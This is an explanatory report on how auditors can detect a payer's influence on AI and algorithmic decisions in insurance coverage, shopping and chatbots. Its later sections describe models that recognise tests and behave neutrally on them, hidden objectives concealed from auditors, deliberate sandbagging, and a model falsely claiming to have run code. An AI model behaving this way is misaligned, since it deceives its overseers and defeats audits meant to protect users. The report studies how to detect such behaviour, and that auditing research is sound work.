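Sometimes a company changes how it pays a vendor in some places but not others. An auditor can then compare how decisions changed in the two sets of places, the same method that could have measured the opioid alert's effect. Suppose denials rise from 8 to 15 percent in states where an insurer starts paying the vendor a share of savings, and from 8 to 10 percent where the fee stays the same. The estimated effect of the new payment is

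(15 − 8) − (10 − 8) = 5 percentage points.

This comparison also assumes that the two groups' denial rates would have changed by the same amount if the payment had stayed the same. The auditor can't observe that, but can check whether the rates moved together in earlier years. If they often drifted 4 or 5 points apart when nobody changed the payment, the result is weak evidence of the payer's influence.

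With 2,000 requests in each group and period, the uncertainty from chance alone runs from about 2.4 to 7.6 points. With 500, the range includes zero. More requests don't help if something else changed in the same states, such as a new medical director. Data from several states that changed at different times would be better evidence than thousands of requests from one state.

An insurer might adopt a savings contract because costs in a state are rising fast, in which case denials might have risen there even without the contract.

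Denial rates also leave out requests that doctors stop making, as with EviCore's heart scans. Suppose a vendor becomes stricter and would refuse 150 of 1,000 requests instead of 80. If doctors stop sending 70 of those 150 because they expect a refusal, the vendor refuses the other 80 out of 930 requests. The denial rate rises from 8 to 8.6 percent, while the number of patients who go without approval rises from 80 to 150. An auditor should therefore count treatments per 1,000 members as well as refusals.

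WISeR, the Medicare pilot that pays vendors from savings, also introduced wider prior authorization in its six states. Medicare chose those states partly because it could easily compare them with other states under the same claims contractor, according to KFF. Because the pilot introduced both changes at the same time, that comparison would measure their combined effect. To isolate the effect of the payment formula, Medicare would have to pay some of the vendors a flat fee.

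The national price cut for skin substitutes also took effect on the day the pilot began, and it would skew a comparison of spending between states. In 2024 Medicare spent $674 per person on these products in Oklahoma and $143 in Ohio, so a 90 percent cut would save about $607 per person in Oklahoma and $129 in Ohio even if vendors refused no requests. An auditor should compare the number of treatments instead of spending, or leave skin substitutes out.

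### Why appeals do not reveal the error rate

If a vendor applies a stricter standard where denials are profitable, independent reviewers should overturn more of those denials. An auditor could group denials by how much the vendor earns from them and compare how often reviewers overturn them in each group. This is called an outcome test because it judges decisions by what happens to them later.

The latest full counts for Medicare Advantage are from 2024. As noted earlier, patients or doctors appealed 11.5 percent of denials, and 80.7 percent of those appeals at least partly succeeded. Reversals therefore covered 9.3 percent of all denials, and insurers upheld another 2.2 percent. Nobody tested the remaining 88.5 percent. Even if every appeal reached the right answer, the error rate among all denials would depend on those untested cases:

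| Share of uncontested denials that were wrong | Error rate among all denials |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 9.3% |
| 10% | 18.1% |
| 40% | 44.7% |
| 80.7% | 80.7% |
| 100% | 97.8% |

Only the fourth row matches the reversal rate, and it does so only if people appeal at random. Figures from 2019 suggest that this assumption may be very wrong. Patients and doctors appealed 7.5 percent of denials that year, and more than eight in ten appeals succeeded, according to KFF. The federal review described earlier found that 13 percent of the refused requests in its sample from that year should have been approved. If both sets of figures described the same denials, appeals would have reversed about 6 in every 100. Of the 92 or so denials that nobody appealed, about 7 would have been wrong, or roughly 8 percent, compared with more than 80 percent of those that people appealed.

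A successful appeal does not always mean that the insurer made an error. The first refusal may have followed the rules because the doctor left out a document and supplied it later.

Reversal rates also depend on who hears the appeal. In 2025, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67 percent of appealed denials, compared with 47 percent in privately run Medicaid plans and 43 percent in plans from the federal insurance marketplace. In Medicare Advantage, a denial that the insurer upholds goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Federal inspectors, cited by KFF, have suggested that this leads insurers to consider appeals more carefully, so the higher reversal rate may reflect more careful review rather than worse initial decisions.

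Reversal rates also vary by type of treatment. In 2022, contractors for traditional Medicare reversed 63.9 percent of appealed denials for medical equipment but only 22.2 percent for certain outpatient hospital services.

An outcome test can mislead even if someone reviews every denial. Suppose two vendors apply the same standard and each denies 100 requests. Independent reviewers overturn half of the borderline denials and none of the clear ones. If the first vendor has 10 borderline denials and the second has 50, reviewers overturn 5 of the first vendor's denials and 25 of the second's. The second vendor looks five times as bad only because more of the requests it received were borderline.

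Doctors with no stake in the outcome could re-examine a random sample of denials without being told who issued each one. If 13 percent of 400 sampled denials are wrong, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way. Outsiders usually can't draw such a sample. They can collect denial letters from volunteers, but people who feel wronged are more likely to send one.

### What insurers now publish

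Since 31 March 2026, Medicare Advantage plans and several other kinds of insurer have had to publish the shares of requests they approve and deny, along with response times. In Medicare Advantage, denial rates for standard requests in 2025 ranged from 5 percent at Elevance to 17 percent at UnitedHealth Group. Insurers do not have to publish the number of requests, the treatments involved or the reasons for refusal.

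Without counts, the percentages can mislead. The older figures that insurers send to Medicare include them, and for 2024 they give a different picture:

| Insurer | Requests per member | Share denied | Denials per 100 members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UnitedHealth Group | 1.0 | 12.8% | 12.8 |
| Humana | 2.2 | 5.8% | 12.8 |
| Elevance | 3.0 | 4.2% | 12.6 |
| Centene | 2.9 | 12.3% | 35.7 |

UnitedHealth's denial rate was three times Elevance's, but the two companies denied almost the same number of requests per member, because Elevance required approval more often and nearly always gave it. Exempting doctors with good records from needing approval can also raise an insurer's denial rate, because it removes requests that the insurer would have approved.

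Insurers don't have to use a standard format for prior authorization data. KFF's *Insurers’ Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight* (April 2026) reported that UnitedHealthcare's published approval rate for Medicare Advantage was 95 percent. That does not fit with the 17 percent denial rate for standard requests in KFF's August analysis, unless the two figures cover different requests, count them differently or reflect a revision.

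The new statistics are not detailed enough to detect a payer's influence, because an auditor needs to compare treatments that are profitable to refuse with ones that are not, and a single average combines the two. Washington and Massachusetts publish figures by type of service, so an auditor could compare the figures from before and after an insurer there changes a vendor's contract. Medicare is testing how to collect figures by plan and service in 2026 and expects to extend this to all plans in 2027.

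### Test accounts and donated data

An auditor of a feed, shop or chatbot can set up test accounts, send the same queries from each and record what appears. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) is a careful example. The researchers gave every model the same 3,024 choices between doctors, using three descriptions of the patient and nine wordings of the request. Before the main test, they fixed the choices and their analysis plan, and recorded a digital fingerprint of the design so that any later change could be detected. They also repeated some questions five times and reversed the order of the information about each doctor.

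Fixing the plan in advance matters because an auditor who tests 20 innocent companies at the 5 percent significance level should expect one false alarm. Fixing the plan also stops the auditor from choosing the measure of influence after seeing which one makes a company look worst.

A chatbot can change during an audit. When Maier and colleagues repeated the flight experiment, GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight 45 percent of the time, while the original study's results implied a rate of about 71 percent. They think the most likely explanation is that OpenAI had changed the model without changing its name. Auditors who test one sponsor in March and another in June could mistake a model update for a sponsor's influence, so they should test both sponsors at the same time.

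Outsiders can sometimes test for a payer's influence by paying. A record label could enrol a random half of its tracks in Spotify's Discovery Mode and compare how often listeners hear the two halves. A seller could advertise a random half of its products and check whether a shop's chatbot mentions them more often outside the labelled advertisements. Because the paid items are chosen at random, quality can't explain a consistent difference. The test covers only payments that outsiders can make. Advertising can also raise a product's sales, which may then improve its ranking even if the system doesn't directly favour advertised products.

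Test accounts have no friends, habits or real purchases, so a personalised service may not show them what it shows typical users. Browsing data donated by real users, such as the volunteers in the Amazon study, avoid this problem. But volunteers may differ from other users, and their records don't include the items that the site left out.

An auditor can also ask people what they wanted to see. When Twitter users were asked, they wanted the political posts chosen by the ranking less than those in a chronological feed. An auditor can conclude from such a gap that a ranking does not give people what they say they want, but cannot tell why. The company may have put its revenue first, or its engineers may have wrongly believed that clicks reveal what people value.

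### When a system recognises a test

A company could treat test cases more fairly than real ones, and a model could learn to do so without being told to. Some test cases are easy to spot, such as an account opened yesterday that asks about 500 mattresses, or a patient description copied from a medical textbook.

A payer's influence looks smaller in an audit if the system recognises test cases and behaves neutrally on them. If payment changes the denial rate by 6 points but the system recognises half the test cases, the audit will show a change of only 3 points. The sample needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size, so the auditor needs about four times as many cases. If the system recognises every test case, the audit can't detect the influence with any sample size.

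Auditors can make their tests harder to detect by varying the wording, spreading queries over time and using accounts with an ordinary history. They can also compare what test accounts see with data donated by real users. If real users with similar queries see many more sponsored products, the system may be detecting the tests, though personalisation could produce the same gap. Natural experiments and outcome tests avoid the problem of detection because they use decisions about real people.

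### When the payer never changes

Some systems have served the same payer on the same terms since launch. If every vendor keeps the same share of savings in every state, an auditor cannot isolate the effect of that share with a before-and-after comparison. The auditor also has no neutral version to submit in a paired test. Collecting more data does not solve this, because all of it comes from a system with the same interest behind it.

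The auditor then needs an independent standard of what users need. For the opioid alert, the CDC guideline was that standard. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared models with physicians on whether a patient should manage at home, see a clinician or receive further resources such as tests. It counted missed care and unnecessary care separately, which matters because an insurer gains from the first and a hospital from the second. A 2025 study of nine models also used physicians' decisions as a baseline, according to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study*. The physicians who set a standard must have no stake of their own, which rules out doctors who earn a fee for each treatment.

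Comparing a model's recommendations with its own ratings of the options is an easier but weaker test. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) asked 41 models for mental health advice and had 29 of them rate the possible treatments. They mostly recommended what they rated highly. When users asked about a particular type of treatment, however, the models more often named options whose suitability as a first choice they had rated below zero. If a shopping chatbot named products it had rated poorly, and did so mainly when they were sponsored, its operator would need to explain why. But a model whose training favoured a sponsor might also rate the sponsor's products highly, and the comparison would then miss the sponsor's influence.

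An auditor can also compare a model's ordinary answers with those it gives when told to represent a particular party. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) cites an experiment in which Yu and colleagues had a model consider the same clinical case from different stakeholders' perspectives. If a chatbot's ordinary answers resemble those it gives when told to represent the insurer, the auditor has a reason to look further, but not proof that an insurer influenced the chatbot.

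Comparing a system's decisions with a standard reveals errors, but ordinary errors can look like influence. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests, of which 900 deserve approval. A neutral system that gets 5 percent of each kind wrong will refuse 45 valid requests and approve 5 invalid ones. Of these 50 mistakes, 45 save the insurer money, even though the system is equally likely to err on either kind of request. An auditor should therefore compare the two error rates, not the numbers of mistakes. Even unequal rates may have an innocent cause, such as doctors' notes that leave out facts needed for approval.

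### Combining the designs

Outsiders can combine a natural experiment with an expert review to estimate how many wrong refusals a new payment caused. Neither method is enough alone, because the experiment can show only that the payment increased refusals, and the review can show only which refusals were wrong.

In the earlier example, suppose independent doctors review random samples of the refusals from both groups of states:

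| | Requests refused | Share of refusals that were wrong | Wrong refusals per 100 requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New payment, before | 8% | 10% | 0.8 |
| New payment, after | 15% | 20% | 3.0 |
| Same fee, before | 8% | 10% | 0.8 |
| Same fee, after | 10% | 10% | 1.0 |

Wrong refusals rose by 2.2 per 100 requests under the new payment and by 0.2 elsewhere. If the two groups would otherwise have changed alike, the payment led the vendor to make about 2 more wrong refusals per 100 requests, which denied people care they should have had, and 3 more justified ones, which stopped some waste. An auditor who looked only at the denial rate could not have distinguished the wrong refusals from the justified ones.

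Agreement between study designs is most informative when the designs have different weaknesses. Ten paired tests that use the same textbook patients can all fail because the system recognises the patients. A paired test on a public chatbot is unlikely to mislead in the same way as a comparison of real users' results before and after a new advertising contract. If the two disagree, the auditor should first check whether the test ran on the same version of the system that real users had.

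## What could an auditor with inside access check, and who can demand it?

An auditor with inside access can read the contract that gives the payer its stake and trace how it affected staff and software. Some regulators and courts can compel a company to open these records, but few can obtain all the relevant ones.

### A checklist

The contract comes first because it shows which decisions earn money, and so which way to look for a tilt in everything else.

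| What to check | Finding that would point to payer influence | Innocent explanation to exclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Contract and payment formula | The vendor earns more when the system refuses, bills or promotes more | Fees rise only because some cases take more work |
| 2. Label | Developers passed over a better label for one that includes the payer's gain | The data held no better label at the time |
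| 3. Log of threshold changes | Changes follow missed savings targets and mostly favour the payer | New medical guidance, or a review that looked for both kinds of error |
| 4. Staff targets and bonuses | Staff lose pay or face discipline if stays run long | Managers use the figures only to plan staffing |
| 5. Measures used to approve releases | The company drops versions that serve users better but earn less | The dropped versions were slow or unreliable |
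| 6. Hidden instructions | Deleting a sentence about a sponsor changes the recommendation | A shop's assistant openly covers only the shop's products |

The auditor can check a label by retraining the model on a different one, as the researchers who studied the care-management tool did. Retraining can also clear a company of suspicion. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) swapped advertisers' names in 2,000 test pairs and found that a model rated one retailer above most others. Removing a random half of that retailer's training examples made little difference, but removing half of its "good" and "fair" examples lowered its position relative to the others. The mix of labels therefore explains at least part of the preference, which an auditor who stopped at the name swap might have attributed to a payment from the retailer.

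An auditor with a log of threshold changes can count how many favoured the payer. Suppose a company changed a threshold 12 times and 10 of the changes favoured the payer. If each change were equally likely to go either way, 10 or more would favour the payer only about 2 percent of the time. The auditor should then check the recorded reasons, because a series of new medical guidelines could push every change in the same direction.

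An auditor could check whether referrals rise just before managers review staff targets. If managers check average stays at the end of each month, coordinators who are over their target have a reason to refer more patients to physicians in the last week. A rise among those coordinators alone would suggest that the target is driving referrals. If all coordinators' referrals rise, the cause is more likely to be something like a monthly staffing pattern.

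An auditor can use release records to estimate the payer's weight, w, which a user who sees only the final product cannot work out. Suppose a company measures its own gain and the user's benefit on the same scale. It rejects a version that would give users 1 more and itself 2 less, so w must be above 1/3. It also rejects a version that would give itself 3 more and users 2 less, so w must be below 2/5. The estimate depends on how accurately the company measures users' benefit, and it assumes managers applied the same standard both times.

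The auditor needs a dated archive of the hidden instructions, because a deployer can change them within minutes. The auditor can then rerun old questions with the sponsor's sentence removed, or with a rival's name replacing the sponsor's.

### What the UnitedHealth order opened

A 9 March 2026 order in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, shows how much of this list a court may order a company to disclose. The judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the goals, projected savings, staff incentives and oversight behind nH Predict, but refused requests for the tool's data, rules and source code. UnitedHealth had 21 days to comply. It also had to name everyone involved in developing the tool and give contact details for the staff who helped decide to end coverage for 300 members.

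The refusal also covered the medical guidelines behind the tool, so the patients gained access to much of items 1, 4 and 5 but not to the material they would need to check the label.

They could learn from that half whether UnitedHealth wanted shorter stays and gave its staff a reason to deliver them. If a planning paper forecast $40 million in savings from ending stays two days sooner, and a staff review rewarded coordinators for matching that forecast, the two documents would be strong evidence of motive and pressure. They would not show whether patients needed those two days. Internal tests of the tool's accuracy could help answer that, and the order covers documents that analyse nH Predict.

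Finding no savings target in the documents would not show that the tool's forecasts are sound. If developers trained it on stays that insurers had already cut short, it could predict stays that are too short without anyone having asked for that.

The 300 members could provide better evidence than a few memorable emails. If the lawyers choose them at random and find that staff followed the forecast in 60 percent of cases, the margin of error is between 5 and 6 percentage points. The lawyers would still need to compare those cases with the patients' medical records, because an accurate forecast should often match a careful physician's judgment.

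The judge refused the code as irrelevant to the remaining contract claims, but it might well be relevant in a case about whether the forecasts were biased.

The material UnitedHealth handed over will not be publicly available, although parts may emerge as the case proceeds, according to *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a class action on nearly identical facts, according to Potter. Another court may therefore have to decide what patients in such cases can see.

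### Looking for a hidden preference in a model

A language model can favour a sponsor because of its training, even if its instructions never mention one. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could find a hidden aim in a model. The model had been trained to exploit flaws in the scoring of its answers and to conceal this. One symptom was that it recommended bottled water too often. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which could only send it queries, did not.

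In July 2025 Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* repeated the game with AI agents in place of people. A single agent found the hidden aim in 13 percent of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 percent, partly because single agents tended to fixate on an early guess. Success depended on searching the training data and examining the model's internal workings.

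Access to a model's internal workings does not always help so much. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator that could only chat with a model identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. The most effective tool had a second model write many varied texts for the audited model to continue, and it raised the success rate to 58 percent. Tools that examined the model's internals were less effective than this one. On the models hardest to audit, the average success rate across tools was 22.2 percent.

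These rates would overstate what an auditor could prove about a real product. Every model in *AuditBench* had something to find, and the investigator could submit ten guesses and needed only one to be right. If an auditor did the same with a chatbot that had nothing to find, every guess would be a false accusation.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could tell models that deliberately underperform from innocent ones. In a trial, a team spent 40 hours of work on five models and put the chance of guilt at no more than 30 percent for each of the three innocent ones. The team's best evidence against a guilty model was a set of obviously deliberate errors in computer code, which auditors would not find in a model that only praises a sponsor slightly too warmly.

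*Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) describes one of two newer methods meant to make a faint preference easier to detect. The researchers gave a small model a hidden preference for the soft drink Fanta. They then attached a small add-on to a copy of the model without that preference and trained it to imitate the first model. The add-on was too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it captured mainly the most consistent one, the preference for Fanta. One auditing tool found the preference in 33 percent of sessions with the first model and in all 30 sessions with the altered copy.

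This method suits a deployer that hires a vendor to adapt a publicly available model, because the deployer can obtain the original. It does not help if a model was biased from the start and no other version exists. The result may overstate how well the method works, since the researchers implanted the preference in a way that resembles how the add-on works.

The other method needs no clean copy, but it does need a comparison. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, retrained a small random share of a model's adjustable weights on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour learns it faster. For example, one Qwen model sometimes claims to have run computer code when it has not. When they retrained only 5 percent of the weights, this behaviour reached 64 percent of the level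 it reached when they retrained all of them. For two behaviours the model was not known to have, the figure was zero.

An auditor could use the same idea to compare how quickly a shopping chatbot learns to praise a sponsor with how quickly it learns to praise an equally well-known rival. The auditor would have to already suspect that sponsor, but would not need to know which questions bring out the preference. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit. No test of a model's weights can find a strict threshold or a bonus for short stays, because these lie outside the model.

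### Who can demand access

Legislators and courts have so far obtained the most revealing documents about insurers. But legislators choose whom to investigate, and patients who sue must survive a motion to dismiss before they can obtain documents.

Public-records law applies only to the government's side of an arrangement. The Electronic Frontier Foundation could use it to obtain the WISeR records because a federal agency runs the pilot, but could not use it to make a private insurer release its contract with a claims vendor. The US Freedom of Information Act also lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

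Insurance regulators can examine a company without waiting for a customer to sue, as they did with Allstate's use of Colossus. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together the American state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI. It tells insurers that examiners may ask about their AI systems, the data behind them and their vendor contracts, but it applies only in states that adopt it.

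California went further with its Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. Under the act, only clinicians can deny coverage on medical grounds, and the state can inspect health insurers' software. Federal law overrides most such state laws for Medicare Advantage plans.

From January 2024, a Medicare rule required those plans to base coverage decisions on the individual patient's circumstances. Guidance issued the next month explained that a predicted length of stay could not by itself justify ending coverage, which addresses nearly the same practice as the complaint about nH Predict. However, a plan could comply and still use the forecast to decide when to review a patient's coverage. The rule also gives patients no right to inspect the software.

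European law gives outsiders more access to online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must explain the main criteria behind their recommendations. The largest must also explain the design and testing of their ranking systems if regulators ask. Since 29 October 2025, approved researchers have been able to apply for the largest platforms' internal data to study risks to society, including risks to consumer protection. A 2019 regulation requires platforms to disclose whether sellers can pay for a higher rank, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing it because newer laws overlap with it.

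Since January 2025, certified medical-records software in the United States that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, including who paid for it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). ONC, the health department office that oversees certification, finalised a rule on 26 October 2026 that drops this requirement. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) reports that the rule's changes as a whole should save $1.55 billion.

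The requirement is still formally in force in early December 2026 but will end soon. Under ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), most changes take effect on 27 December, 60 days after publication, and the rest on 1 January 2027. Removing the requirement is a limited loss, because a funder's name shows a hospital whose interest to look for but not whether that interest changed the tool.

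### A duty of loyalty

Each of these powers lets someone look for influence after the payer has a stake, while a duty of loyalty would address the stake itself. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* argues that the developer of an AI assistant takes on this duty by designing a product that presents itself as acting for its users and invites them to rely on it. Users cannot inspect the assistant's training or control how the developer changes it. The paper compares the developer to a trustee who invests a client's money in a venture from which the trustee profits. The trustee does wrong even if the investment does well, because the client was entitled to a judgement free of that conflict of interest.

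Correcting a system's answers does not fulfil the duty, because the conflict remains. The developer must eliminate the conflict or, if it cannot, neutralise it, for example by separating the staff responsible for revenue from those who design the system, and by recording the reasons for each decision. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity.

The argument concerns assistants that people use over long periods, not claims software, but the same steps would change insurance contracts. Paying WISeR's vendors a flat fee would eliminate the conflict, which remains under the quality score. Cigna describes a separation of teams at EviCore that may shield the reviewers from commercial pressure, but the duty would also require whoever sets the threshold to be separate from whoever is responsible for savings.

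*Who Does Your AI Work For?* would also let a chatbot disclose a conflict or, if the conflict is serious enough, decline to answer. A chatbot funded by payday lenders would have to say so when a user asked about loans. Disclosure looks like the weakest of these remedies, because warnings and labels barely reduced how often people chose sponsored books in the experiment on e-book readers.

Khan and Pozen, who criticised a similar proposal for online platforms, objected that the conflict is built into the companies' business and that courts could not enforce the duty on such a scale. They also feared that calling a company loyal would weaken the case for stronger regulation. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* replies by limiting the duty to assistants that invite reliance and offering it as an addition to regulation. This reduces the enforcement problem but does not solve it. Developers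 often train commercial assistants to increase measured engagement, so current methods may be unable to neutralise the conflict. If so, the duty, taken literally, would require some companies to abandon their business model.

### Secrets, cost and who pays the auditor

Companies object that audits expose trade secrets. The objection is strongest for source code and training data, but bonuses, threshold logs and release criteria reveal much less to a competitor. CMS published WISeR's whole payment formula, and the vendors still compete on their software. An auditor can examine the code on the company's premises and publish only the findings, although other researchers then can't check the auditor's work.

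An audit's cost depends on how much the auditor asks for. UnitedHealth argued that naming everyone involved in ending coverage would cover thousands of current and former employees, and the judge limited the request to the staff for 300 members. At $200 an hour, the 40-hour trial by Taylor and colleagues would cost $8,000, or $1,600 per model. A real audit would cost far more, because the auditor would not start with a single question and five prepared models.

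A company that expects an audit can keep commercial motives out of its records, much as a Practice Fusion employee wanted the return on investment left out of the written proposal to Purdue. Managers can label every threshold change a "clinical update". An auditor should therefore compare the change log with the software's version history and the dates of contract talks, and interview former staff.

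The auditor may also have a financial interest in the result. If an audit firm charges $200,000 a year and hopes to keep a client for ten years, a harsh report puts $2 million at risk. The Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms pay for their own yearly audits. It bars fees that depend on the result and limits other work for the same client, but the auditor still has a reason to want the contract renewed.

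Evidence from another industry suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects whether they report truthfully. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. Because the experiment made these changes together, it cannot show how much the source of payment alone mattered.

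AI developers are often even more closely involved in the audit. Anthropic built its auditing agents and used them to examine its own Claude 4 models. It released materials that let others try the methods, but outsiders cannot repeat the full audit without the same access to Claude. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* proposes that anyone reviewing how a developer monitors harm should have full access to the developer's data, the authority to publish what they find and no commercial tie to the developer. A regulator could prevent such a tie by choosing the auditor itself and paying the fees from a levy on every company.
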